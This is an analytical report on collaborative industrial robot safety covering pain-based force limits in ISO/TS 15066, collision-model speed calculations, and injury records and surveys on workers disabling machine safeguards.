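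A limit can enter a table without being measured, as happened with the neck muscle. The Magdeburg physicians ruled out all tests there because nerves that control vital functions run close to it and a volunteer might briefly lose consciousness and fall, so the researchers estimated the limits from other muscles. In 2019, Behrens and Pliske multiplied the values for the chewing muscle by 1.1, which gave a clamping limit of about 60 newtons. The 2022 paper instead multiplies the values for the temple by 1.2. That method gives 84 newtons when applied to the 2019 figures, or 40% more. The Mainz team and, separately, Han and colleagues did press slowly on the neck, and the Korean result of 57 newtons supports the lower estimate. The Magdeburg team tested impacts on the lowest neck vertebra, which gave a limit of 80 newtons, but none of these studies measured a blow to the neck muscle.

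Even where measurements exist, each applies to a spot a few centimetres across. Behrens and colleagues warn that pain thresholds vary a good deal within small areas, so a limit measured at one spot on the thigh may be wrong for another.

### Pain or injury as the criterion

The Magdeburg researchers themselves doubt that pain is the right criterion. Behrens and colleagues expect limits based on the onset of pain to make robots slow, and they ask whether the lost productivity is justified. They write that, in early findings, the onset of blunt injury, meaning the first bruise or swelling, occurs at about three times the load that first causes pain. They want wider discussion of including the onset of injury in future standards.

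As early as 2014, KAN described a proposal for two new categories of harm. The lower would cover harmless contact that causes no pain, and the upper would cover minor injuries that heal completely without treatment, such as a small bruise with no broken skin. KAN wanted the standards to define both by measured loads rather than by pain itself, which varies from person to person. DGUV already accepts either criterion, depending on the collision risk identified in the application's risk assessment.

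The evidence for the factor of three is thin. Behrens and colleagues know of only one study that looked for the onset of injury in several people, and they call it a pilot. The slides by Behrens and Elkmann show groups of 14, 4 and 3 volunteers, with impacts at four points on the arm and hand. The robot manufacturer Kuka and the carmaker Daimler supported the work, and both would benefit from higher limits. Behrens and Elkmann warn that inspecting the skin misses injuries that an MRI scan reveals. This also weakens the larger pain study's reassuring result, because that team looked and felt for injuries but reports no scans.

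One line in the slides puts the pain thresholds above the injury thresholds, which contradicts the 2022 paper and may be a slip. But some Mainz volunteers bruised even though the machine pressed only as far as their pain threshold, which suggests that the two thresholds are close together for some people at some points on the body. Park and colleagues assumed from the outset that pain comes before mild injury.

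A single multiplier also cannot work for every shape of contact, because tripling a force limit may be harmless with a padded gripper but painful with a narrow one. Behrens and Elkmann describe two impacts at about the same speed and with about the same mass. The first peaked at 928 newtons, but the force was spread widely and the volunteer rated the pain at 3. The second reached only 292 newtons, but its peak pressure was more than four times as high and the pain rating was 4.

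Han and colleagues would go further and base the limits on the most pain a person can bear. On the palm, three-quarters of their volunteers had reached that point by about 390 newtons, nearly three times the current clamping limit. They report little bruising or lasting soreness, and a specialist found that nobody needed hospital treatment. They conclude that robots could be more productive at relatively little extra risk. However, they report no skin reactions of grade 3 or above in the text, but describe grade 3 bleeding under the skin in two photo captions. The volunteers were also young, rested men, and unlike workers hit by a robot, they knew the press was coming and could end it at any moment.

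The current limits probably don't keep people at the onset of pain in blunt impacts on the trunk, though much of this argument assumes they do. At the shoulder joint, the doubled force limit is 420 newtons, while the Magdeburg figure for the onset of pain is 110. At the abdomen, the limit is 2.75 times the measured figure for the onset of pain. If the factor of three between pain and bruising held there, the current limits would already be roughly where bruising starts.

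The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the Magdeburg team strapped the body part in place and used a small disc. When the Korean researchers left the limb free and used larger contact surfaces, their figures for the upper arm and thigh fell between the Magdeburg figures and the current limits. Even so, the argument that the limits are too strict is much stronger for the hand than for the trunk.

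People who want to keep pain as the criterion point to harms that a study of bruises from blunt impacts can't capture. The best evidence concerns sharp tools. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran 720 experiments on pig feet, which are similar in structure to human hands. They struck the feet with an aluminium wedge, a pointed corner and the edge of a thin sheet, at speeds up to about 2 metres a second and with masses typical of light robot arms. The feet hung from a pendulum and could swing away when hit.

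Nearly half the impacts cut the skin, and 19 damaged tendon or bone. At speeds up to about half a metre a second, only the pointed corner cut the skin, and it did so in one in six impacts on the heavier of the two simulated human arms. In the team's earlier tests with the foot held in place, the skin cut easily from a quarter of a metre a second. Dead tissue can't bruise or feel pain, so the tests probably understate minor harm.

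ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp contact, as supporters of looser limits can point out, but in practice a limit raised for a rounded plastic cap may still apply when the arm picks up a bracket with a raw edge.

The 29 points do not include the eye, so there is no pain measurement to use as a limit or to multiply by a factor of three. No ethics committee would let researchers test how hard a gripper can hit an eye before damaging it. The only sensible limit is to keep the tool away from the eye.

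Repeated contact is a better argument for the pain criterion. If the bracket worker takes 360 brackets an hour for eight hours and the arm bumps her hand once in every thousand handovers, it will bump her about three times a shift and more than 600 times a year. The Magdeburg pilot left more than a week between impacts, so it shows only what one blow does to a rested arm. In Mainz, bruises appeared only in places the machine had already pressed. A blow just too weak to bruise her hand on Monday morning might well bruise it by that afternoon, and a limit at the onset of pain leaves some margin for this.

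Falls are harder to connect to either criterion. Someone who jumps back from an unexpected touch may trip over a pallet and break a hip, and the experiments could not have detected this danger. In Magdeburg, straps and cushions held the volunteers' bodies in place. In the 2024 Korean study, the men standing for thigh impacts held a support so they would not fall. A light touch can also startle someone, so a lower force limit would prevent only some of these falls. Predictable robot movements and a clear floor would probably prevent more.

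The onset of injury is therefore a defensible criterion for a blunt tool that can reach only the hands and forearms of healthy adults, provided a larger study confirms the factor of three between pain and injury and includes repeated impacts. For other parts of the body, and for people unlike the volunteers, the gap between pain and injury serves as a safety margin. It covers weak spots, illnesses and repeated impacts that nobody has measured, and a committee that tripled the limits would remove it.

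### Which limits the data can support

The measurements can narrow the argument about how much force on a clamped hand is acceptable. At the 75th percentile, slight pain in the palm starts at roughly 85 to 105 newtons in the Korean data and 160 to 190 in the Magdeburg data. The studies used different contact surfaces, which may explain part of the gap. The current limit of 140 newtons falls between the two ranges. A committee that chose it as a floor could fairly say that, for blunt contact, it allows slight pain but probably no injury to a healthy adult. A 400-newton limit would allow about as much force as most young men can stand.

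The differences in pain threshold between body parts are more reliable than any single threshold. In the Mainz, Magdeburg and Han studies, the chewing muscle started to hurt at between a quarter and a third of the force that hurt the pad of the index finger. A floor that set one force limit for the whole body would therefore be far too loose for the face or needlessly strict for the fingers. If a robot arm can't detect which body part it is touching, its manufacturer has to use the lowest limit for any part the arm can reach, or keep the arm away from the face.

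The choice of percentile, the mix of men and women and the decision to allow a bruise are value judgements. Researchers can calculate how each choice changes the limit, as the Magdeburg model already does for sex, but somebody has to make each choice and justify it. Some people would want the floor to cover only threats to life, and these experiments stopped far short of life-threatening harm.

These studies give a committee no measurements for blows to the neck muscle, for the eyes, or for children and frail people. The committee can forbid contact, or it can divide an adult figure by a generous factor and admit that the result is a guess. A company designing a kitchen robot whose gripper moves at the height of a two-year-old's face already faces this choice, and researchers are unlikely ever to get permission for the experiment that would supply the missing measurement.

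## What a looser limit buys in speed and costs in force

A robot program needs a speed rather than a pain threshold, and the production manager wants that speed to be higher. ISO/TS 15066 converts permitted force into speed with a simple collision model, and the 2025 standard keeps the method unchanged. The model shows how much faster the robot can move for each extra newton of permitted force. It also shows that other factors, such as whether a hand can move out of the way, can make a bigger difference to speed.

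### From a force to a speed

The model represents the robot and the person as two blocks joined by a spring. One block has the robot's effective mass, m_R, which is the part of the arm's mass that takes part in the collision. The other has the effective mass of the body part, m_H. The spring represents soft tissue, and its stiffness, k, is the force needed per unit of compression, for example 25 newtons per millimetre for the chest. The robot approaches the person at relative speed v.

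On contact, the spring starts to compress, which slows the robot and pushes the body part away. Compression is greatest at the moment when both are moving at the same speed, V. Their total momentum has not changed, so:

m_R × v = (m_R + m_H) × V

Before contact, the kinetic energy was ½ m_R v². At greatest compression it is ½ (m_R + m_H) V². Substituting for V, the difference between the two is:

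½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Physicists call μ the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. The missing energy is now in the spring, and a spring under force F holds energy F²/2k, so:

½ μ v² = F²/2k, which gives v = F/√(μk)

If F is the largest permitted force, v is the highest permitted speed. Zanella and colleagues reach the same result, although the last form of their speed equation mistakenly has the stored energy U where it needs √(2U).

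Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the speed limit too cautious because the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, with no bounce, while most real collisions have some. Zanella and colleagues argue that the bounce is irrelevant because it comes after the force has peaked. The derivation of the limit supports them, since it ends at the moment of greatest compression and doesn't depend on what happens next.

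### One arm, several contacts

A UR10e, the larger relative of the bracket arm, has an effective mass of about 15 kg by the specification's rule when its gripper is empty. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the body. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and the hand has 0.6 kg and 75 newtons per millimetre. Both have a force limit of 140 newtons for sustained pressing and twice that for a brief impact. The face has an effective mass of 4.4 kg, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of 65 newtons, which the specification does not double for a brief impact.

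| Contact | Force limit | Reduced mass | Highest speed | Energy into the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 280 N | 10.9 kg | 0.54 m/s | 1.6 J |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 0.58 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.52 J |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.13 J |
| Face, free to move | 65 N | 3.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.03 J |
| Chest, with the limit tripled | 840 N | 10.9 kg | 1.61 m/s | 14 J |

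A trapped hand cannot recoil, so it behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, and the reduced mass becomes the robot's full 15 kg.

If a committee accepted bruising instead of pain as its criterion and tripled the force limit for the chest, the arm could move three times as fast, because the permitted speed rises in proportion to force. Energy rises with the square of the force, so the tissue would have to absorb nine times as much. Over a 60-centimetre movement, the robot would save about three-quarters of a second. The model's spring would compress by 34 millimetres instead of 11, and a real chest probably does not have the same stiffness at that depth.

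For the hand, being able to move away affects the permitted speed more than the choice of limit does. The arm may travel ten times as fast towards a free hand as towards a trapped one. A factor of two comes from the lower force limit for sustained pressing, and a factor of five from the trapped hand's inability to recoil. By comparison, moving the finger pad's pressure limit from the 75th percentile to the 10th would reduce both the limit and the speed by a factor of about three. Tripling the limit for a trapped hand would raise the speed to 0.40 metres a second, whereas moving a fixture so that the hand always has room to escape would raise it to 1.35 without changing the limit.

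The chest is different because it is already heavy compared with the robot arm. If a worker has her back to a wall, her chest can't recoil, but that by itself lowers the permitted speed by only 15%.

A robot arm can safely hit a free hand at 1.35 metres a second only because the hand is so light. The arm carries nearly 14 joules at that speed, and about half a joule goes into the hand before the hand is moving as fast as the arm. If the hand is resting on the bench, the same formula gives a force of about 1,400 newtons, ten times the limit for a trapped hand. A real arm would detect the contact and brake, but the force would probably still be far over the limit.

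Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification changes the force limit for sustained contact but not the collision model, so an integrator can easily correct one without the other. An integrator who uses 140 newtons but leaves the mass of the hand at 0.6 kg gets a speed of 0.67 metres a second. For a trapped hand, the model gives a force of about 710 newtons at that speed, five times what the integrator meant to allow.

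Contact area can change the permitted speed by nearly as much, because the pressure limit governs narrow contacts. A bracket edge touching 0.2 square centimetres of the back of the hand is allowed only 38 newtons of force, and the permitted speed towards a trapped hand falls to less than 4 centimetres a second. If a flat face leads instead, the full 140 newtons are allowed again. Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the area from one to two square centimetres doubles the permitted speed, but on the back of the hand the force limit governs above about three-quarters of a square centimetre.

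### How heavy the arm is

The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. Svarny and colleagues applied this rule to the UR10e and got 15 kg, while Kirschner and colleagues, using the manufacturer's figures for each joint, got 10.9 kg. For a trapped hand, the difference changes the calculated speed by about 17%.

The larger problem is that the rule takes no account of posture. A swinging door is easier to stop at the handle than near the hinge, although its mass is the same in both places. A robot arm's effective mass similarly depends on its posture and on the direction in which it hits. Engineers can calculate it from:

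1/m_R = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction of the impact, M describes how the arm's mass resists movement at each joint, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the point that makes contact. Benzi and colleagues warn that accurate values for M are not always available, so many integrators could not do this calculation.

For an arm made by Franka Emika, the rule gives an effective mass of 5.5 kg, while Kirschner and colleagues calculated 2.9 kg. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for the same make of arm in postures across its workspace. Depending on the body part, the rule allowed on average only 56% to 90% of the speed that the posture-based mass allowed. But they warn that the rule permits too much speed in a posture where the arm is effectively heavier than the rule assumes.

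In tests, the formula was sometimes too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough. Kirschner and colleagues simulated contact with a person's back at speeds the formula allows for a back that is free to move. The simulated back could not recoil, which made the test demanding, yet six of the eight measured forces were below the 420-newton limit. The other two were about 24 newtons above it. In the same team's trapped-hand tests, the formula mostly allowed too much force, and the better estimate of the Franka arm's mass did not help, because a lower mass justified a higher speed. Since a more accurate mass does not make the formula safe for a trapped hand, something else must be missing from it.

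### When the motors keep pushing

The model leaves out the robot's motors. It represents the robot as a block that coasts into the person, but a real arm's motors may keep driving it forward until the controller reacts.

The best evidence comes from Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), who measured 2,250 collisions in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*. They tested a UR10e and a Kuka iiwa, both built for work near people, and a Kuka Cybertech, a conventional industrial robot weighing about 255 kg. They worked out each arm's apparent mass from the force recorded over time. In some slow impacts the UR10e behaved like a 60 kg object, although its calculated effective mass was 12.5 kg. They suggest that the controller's behaviour must be part of the explanation.

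After the first impact, the UR10e usually bounced back and the iiwa kept pressing, as in the team's earlier tests. At some speeds the iiwa pressed with more than the permitted 140 newtons. The Cybertech also kept pushing, and in one position its force passed 500 newtons at speeds above 0.3 metres a second, even though it was fitted with a padded sensor that signalled it to stop. One impact at 0.4 metres a second shifted the table holding the measuring device.

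Yet when the device was free to slide away, the Cybertech stayed below 280 newtons at speeds up to 0.6 metres a second, even without padding. The sliding part weighed 5.3 kg, far more than a hand, so the force on a free hand should have been even lower. A quarter-tonne industrial robot can therefore pass the force test for a free hand but fail it badly for a trapped one.

A speed limit alone therefore can't protect a trapped hand. If a 15 kg arm touches the hand at 1 centimetre a second, the formula gives a force of about 11 newtons. If the motors then keep driving, the force can climb to the controller's force limit. On the UR10e that Svarny and colleagues tested, the second most restrictive preset allowed a tool force of 120 newtons, but the least restrictive allowed 250, well above the 140 permitted for sustained pressing. Someone who moves the slider to gain speed may also loosen the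 only setting that limits the force of a slow squeeze.

The formula also uses relative speed, so the person's own movement counts. *Robots and COVID-19* (2020) puts the top speed of a human arm at about 1.5 metres a second. By the formula, a worker who swings her hand at that speed into a stationary 15 kg robot arm would hit it with about 310 newtons. That is over the limit, and no setting on the robot can prevent it.

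### What the limits cost in time

*Robots and COVID-19* also reports that collaborative robots had to run below 0.25 metres a second, a sixth of that top arm speed, under the standards and safety technology of the time. It adds that one slow station on a production line holds up the other assembly steps.

Force limits slow a robot most when it has the least information about its surroundings. For their Franka arm, Zanella and colleagues calculated average permitted speeds of 2.2 metres a second for the hand, 1.5 to 1.8 for the trunk and 0.22 for the face, assuming nothing can get trapped. An arm that can't tell body parts apart must keep to the face's speed everywhere. If trapping is also possible, and the integrator uses the specification's rule for the mass, the speed falls to 0.10 metres a second. A factory would lose less than these calculated speeds suggest, because an arm also spends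 time gripping, accelerating and waiting for people.

Stops and slowdowns also make the length of each cycle hard to predict. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) identifies them as a major source of variation, because they depend on where people are. A planner who needs a bracket every ten seconds may have to allow twelve seconds for each one.

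The time lost has been calculated more often than measured. In *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) covered a UR10e robot arm with pressure-sensitive pads and had it collide with a person once in each run of a simple pick-and-place task. With every pad at its most sensitive, the robot stopped at every touch and a run took 9.96 seconds on average. The researchers then adjusted the pads' sensitivity 25 times a second, based on the force expected from each part of the arm given its speed and effective mass. The robot then ignored touches estimated to be well within the limits, and the average fell to 7.28 seconds.

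That is a 27% saving without a higher force limit, but nearly all of it comes from a five-second penalty the team added to a run whenever the robot reacted to a collision, to represent the time someone would need to restart it. A robot that touches someone once in a thousand cycles would save almost no time. The same caution applies to the team's follow-up, *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), which included trapped contacts and reports a productivity gain of over 45% in a mock task with collisions.

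### Gaining speed under the same limit

The easiest way to save time is often to slow the arm only where safety requires it. Suppose the 15 kg arm carries brackets 60 centimetres from the tray to the worker and could trap her hand only in the last 10. Ignoring acceleration, the trip takes 4.5 seconds if the arm keeps to the trapped-hand speed all the way. If it travels at the chest limit of 0.54 metres a second for the first 50 centimetres and slows to the trapped-hand speed for the last 10, the trip takes 1.7 seconds. Tripling the trapped-hand limit along the whole path would cut the trip to 1.5 seconds. Slowing only for the last 10 centimetres would therefore give the business nearly all the benefit of the looser limit without pressing any harder on anyone's hand, provided that the layout rules out trapping, and contact with the face, along the first 50 centimetres.

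A lighter arm helps most where trapping is possible. Halving the effective mass from 15 to 7.5 kg raises the allowed speed for a trapped hand by 41%, from 0.13 to 0.19 metres a second. For a free hand it adds only 2%, because the hand is much lighter than either arm. Adding a 10 kg workpiece to the gripper cuts the trapped-hand speed by almost a quarter but barely affects the free-hand speed, so an integrator who tested only free contact might conclude that the payload made no difference.

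An arm's posture also affects its effective mass. An arm with a spare joint can reach the same point in several postures, and its controller can choose the one with the lowest effective mass in the direction of a likely impact. In simulations, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi used control software to make an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which by the formula would allow it to move faster. In the two-block model, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact on a free hand and about 22 milliseconds after contact on a trapped one, so the software would have to sense the contact and respond within that time. If the software fails, the arm responds with its real mass, so the software would have to be a safety function for a speed limit to rely on this method.

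Padding absorbs energy that would otherwise go into the hand. The pads that Svarny and colleagues tested compress by up to 16 millimetres, with a stiffness of about 3 newtons per millimetre. A fully compressed pad stores 0.38 joules, almost three times what the limit allows a trapped hand to absorb. When the team added this energy to the formula, the permitted speed for the UR10e doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 metres a second.

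In their measurements, padding lowered the peak force by about 40% when the device could slide away. Switching on the pad's sensor made no difference in those tests, probably because the force peaks before an arm has time to brake. With the device fixed in place, padding alone lowered the UR10e's peak force by only 6% on average at the least restrictive preset. Connecting the sensor to the robot's emergency stop lowered it by 56%. The team then measured safe speeds of 0.45 to 0.5 metres a second, more than three times what the formula allows for a trapped hand.

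The arrangement suits jobs where contact is rare, because every touch triggers an emergency stop. A full set of pads cost 9,000 to 16,000 euros, and two members of the team worked for the company that makes them. Pads on the arm also don't protect people from the raw edge of a bracket sticking out in front of it.

Sensing distance allows larger gains in speed because the arm can move fast while nobody is near, but it requires more floor space. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre a second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 to brake. If a person is walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second, they need to be more than a metre apart when the robot receives the signal to stop. At 0.42 metres a second, braking equally hard, the robot needs just under half a metre. The specification adds further allowances for errors in measuring both positions and for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field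 before the sensor detects it.

Better tracking can shrink this distance. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that continually calculate everywhere the robot and the person could reach, and let the robot keep working with someone about 20 centimetres away. A walking person covers 20 centimetres in 0.13 seconds, so the arm must already be slow enough to stop in that time. Ordinary distance monitoring tends to overreact. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses this with a controller that accounts for the person's acceleration and lets the arm change its path slightly as well as slow down.

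Distance sensing and force limiting also work together. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), Svarny, Tesar and colleagues used a depth camera to track a person's head and upper body beside a Kuka iiwa robot arm. In the best-performing setup, the arm could move at up to 1 metre a second until any tracked body part came within a set distance, when the limit dropped to 0.42. The arm stopped only when the head came too close. This gave the head more protection than the hands, which a single speed limit can't do without slowing the arm all the time.

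The camera and its software were not safety-rated, so no factory could have relied on them to keep people safe. If such a system fails to detect a worker's hand, the arm may hit it at full speed. For an arm with the iiwa's effective mass of about 10 kg, moving at 1 metre a second, the formula gives a force of nearly 870 newtons on a trapped hand, assuming no braking.

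## What injury records and studies of disabled safeguards show

The collision formula can estimate how hard a robot arm would hit a trapped hand, but not how often robots injure people or what those people were doing at the time. Researchers have to get that information from compensation claims, mandatory employer reports, and death records. Nobody collected these records to decide who should control a safety limit, and many of the injuries in them involve robots meant to work behind fences.

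### Three sets of American records

Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection of robot injury records in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. They searched the database of Ohio's state insurer, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers, for words such as "robot" and "cobot", and found 2,399 claims. Three reviewers read the one- to three-sentence description of each injury and kept the 1,076 claims that involved a robot.

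Most of the injuries were minor. About 85% of the claims were medical-only, meaning the worker missed no more than seven days, and the median claim cost $532. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Claims from six workers whose injuries left them permanently unable to work account for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

The second set of records covers worse injuries. American employers must tell OSHA about any amputation, lost eye or hospital admission. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of the accidents, which caused 66 injuries, most of them severed fingers or broken bones in the head or trunk. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

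*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in a national census that draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports and news coverage. Of these, 34 involved stationary robots. There were 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, although robots became much more common.

| Records | What gets into them | Cases | Cases a year |
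|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio claims (Suresh and colleagues) | Any injury claim to the state insurer | 1,076 | 54 |
| Severe injury reports (Sanders and colleagues) | Amputation, lost eye or hospital admission | 77 | 10 |
| Deaths (Layne) | Any fatal injury at work | 41 | 1.6 |

Minor and fatal injuries tend to happen in different ways. In Ohio, 28% of claims involved a worker struck by an object or piece of equipment, and 13% involved a worker caught or squeezed by one. Of the 41 deaths, 61% involved someone caught in running machinery, and only five resulted from being struck. This fits the physics of contact, because a body part that can't move away absorbs far more force.

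Many of the Ohio injuries had little to do with how fast or hard a robot moved. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as a back strained while loading parts, and in at least 19% the robot had no power at the time. A tighter speed or force limit would mainly affect the 445 claims (about 41%) in which something struck or caught the worker, and some of those involved falling parts or switched-off machines.

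Falls made up 11% of the claims but 30% of the cost, and five falls in construction account for more than half of the cost of falls. The published figures also don't distinguish between people who fell jumping back from a robot and people who slipped off a ladder while repairing one, so the high cost of falls doesn't show that robots startle people into tripping.

Suresh and colleagues found 98 claims from temporary agency workers in factories, about one in eleven of all claims. We don't know how many hours these workers spent near robots, so we can't say whether they were at greater risk than permanent staff. Another 22 claims came from janitors and cleaners, who rarely have any say over a robot's settings.

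Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. They could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for some employers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the injury rate across all private employers in the United States also fell by about half between 2001 and 2020, so robot injuries may have followed the general trend. Factories installed many more robots in those years, so injuries per robot probably fell further than the number of claims. The data can't separate the effect of standards from the effects of training, fewer factory jobs or, in the final year, the pandemic.

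### The "collaborative" claims in Ohio

Suresh and colleagues report that 815 of the Ohio claims, or 75.7%, involved collaborative applications. This does not show that robots designed to work beside people cause three-quarters of all robot injuries.

The reviewers had to choose between "collaborative", "autonomous/automatic" and "undetermined" from those one to three sentences. The study's examples of collaborative applications are assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, but robots have done all four behind fences for decades. Welders and related trades filed more claims than any other occupation. The dates are also a problem, because the claims begin in 2001, seven years before Universal Robots sold its first arm and 15 years before ISO published contact limits for work beside robots.

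The study's figures on fencing are another reason not to take the "collaborative" label literally. The reviewers could identify only 336 of the 1,076 robots as uncaged. Even if all 336 were in collaborative applications, the other 479 of the 815 "collaborative" claims involved a robot that was caged or whose description didn't make clear whether it was. The label probably meant, more broadly, that the injured person was working with or on a robot.

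The records also don't show that arms with force limits are safe. Layne writes that most of the deaths he found appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, but his data end in 2017, when few collaborative arms were in use. Some of the descriptions he relied on were also too short to identify the type of robot.

### Maintenance, entry and restart

At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened while someone was maintaining the robot. Layne could tell what kind of maintenance it was in 17 cases. In 12 of those, the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault, all small jobs that constantly come up on a production line. In 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power.

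A typical fatal accident therefore starts with a minor stoppage. Someone enters the robot's space to deal with the stoppage while the robot can still move, and the robot then moves. Most of the records don't have enough detail to show who created that danger, but fuller accounts exist for a few well-known cases.

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes three early accidents in which robots crushed workers. In 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford factory in Michigan was faulty, so Robert Williams was told to fetch parts by hand from a storage rack where the machines were still running. One of them crushed him. Two years later in Japan, Kenji Urada climbed over a fence to repair a robot instead of opening the fence, which would have cut the power. He accidentally set off the arm, which crushed him, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it.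 In 1984, an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot crushed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course only three weeks before.

Blaming only the workers would overlook what some of their employers did. Urada and the die-casting operator both went around a barrier, but Urada's employer had staff working beside a robot they couldn't switch off. Williams didn't go around a barrier; his employer sent him in.

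A more recent death shows how a manufacturer's design can contribute to an accident. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes a 2015 case in which a driverless forklift in a Washington State warehouse stopped because its sensors detected an obstruction. Investigators believe a 45-year-old worker bent under the raised forks to pull away a piece of plastic. The manufacturer instructed workers to press the emergency stop first, because otherwise the forklift would restart by itself once the obstruction was gone. The forklift restarted, and the forks came down on him.

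The investigators recommended that employers put the manufacturer's requirements into written procedures, train workers in them and carry out spot checks. These measures are sensible, but they rely on every worker remembering the procedure every time. If the manufacturer had designed the vehicle to stay stopped until someone deliberately restarted it, a worker who forgot the procedure would still have been protected.

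None of these four accounts mentions anyone raising a speed or force limit. In each case, a barrier, a stop or a shutdown procedure failed. Anyone setting minimum safety requirements will find more support in this evidence for rules about access and restarting than for any particular force limit.

### What the records leave out

Injury counts mean little without the hours people spent near the robots. Ten bruises would be a poor record over 10,000 hours beside an arm but an excellent one over 10 million. None of the three American studies includes those hours, so a safety engineer can't use their injury counts to compare fenced robots with collaborative ones, or plants that have tight limits with plants that have loose ones.

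The records also leave out near misses. If the bracket arm stops two centimetres from a worker's face, nobody files a claim. Many painful knocks also go unrecorded. Suresh and colleagues say their total is too low because workers may fear retaliation, not want to lose working time or not understand the claims system. The contact limits for collaborative applications largely concern such knocks, so the records most often omit the very injuries that the limits are supposed to control.

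The data also don't show whether anyone had changed a safety limit before the injury. The Ohio database holds the worker's age and sex, the size of the employer, the diagnosis, the cost and a brief description. If a robot arm bruised a worker's hand the day after the production manager raised its force limit, the claim might record only that the arm struck her hand. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number in future, and Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed descriptions. A record of the safety settings and who last changed them would be more useful for deciding who should control those settings.

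Similarly, German accident statistics do not explicitly record whether somebody had disabled a safeguard, according to DGUV, so the country's accident insurers asked people who work with machines.

### How often people disable safeguards

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues carried out two surveys in German metalworking for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). They studied safeguards such as guards, interlocked doors and light curtains on machines of all kinds, but not robot force limits.

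For the first survey, 940 people filled in a short questionnaire. About 65% were labour inspectors from the insurers or companies' own safety specialists. On average, they estimated that 37% of protective devices were disabled permanently or some of the time, according to DGUV's full report. Company safety specialists estimated just under a third.

The 37% figure is an estimate, though people often quote it as a count. In its questionnaire, the DGUV asked what percentage of devices were disabled "in your opinion". Inspectors may overestimate how common disabled safeguards are because they spend their working lives looking for them. The press release also changed the figure from 37% of protective devices to at least 37% of machines, which is a different quantity.

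In the second survey, inspectors on routine visits completed 202 detailed forms, one whenever they found a disabled safeguard or someone at the company pointed one out. Because the inspectors recorded only machines with a disabled safeguard, this survey can't show how common disabling safeguards is. It does show that old equipment wasn't the main cause, since 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later and about half carried the CE marking.

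Twenty-seven accidents and 13 near misses had happened at these machines, although the researchers caution that the disabled safeguard was not always the only cause. They also note that inspectors would have noticed a visibly disabled guard more easily than a change in software. Loosening a robot's speed limit likewise leaves no visible sign, such as a missing bolt or an open door.

DGUV repeated the exercise online between 2020 and 2022, this time across all industries, and published the results in *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*. The 839 participants, most of them safety professionals, estimated that people disable safeguards on 27% of machines, 17% temporarily for a particular task and 10% permanently. DGUV considers the permanent cases especially dangerous because they also endanger people who don't know about the change. A robot setting loosened on the day shift can likewise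 endanger a night worker who doesn't know about it.

The drop from 37% to 27% is not good evidence of progress, because the first figure is a share of protective devices in metalworking and the second is a share of machines in every industry. Of the participants, 57% believed the practice had become less common over ten years, and 19% believed it had become more common. But DGUV recruited them through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer.

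Even if the true figure is half the estimate, people disable a safeguard at least some of the time on about one machine in seven. That is too common to blame on a few reckless people, although most machines keep their protection.

### Why they do it, and who knows

Saving time is the main motive for disabling safeguards. In the questionnaire for the 2006 report, 43% of the reasons people volunteered concerned working faster, time pressure or higher output. When inspectors asked the machine operators themselves what they gained, about a quarter mentioned speed or productivity. Many others wanted to see the work better, since guards often block the view.

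The researchers judged that about 30% to 40% of the machines on which people had disabled a safeguard for automatic running or setting up offered no safe way of doing the job with the safeguard working. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, accordingly traces most cases to safeguards designed in a way that doesn't suit how people have to use the machine. For example, if a worker has to open a door to clear a jam but can't find the jam once opening the door has stopped the machine, the design gives her a reason to disable the door's safeguard.

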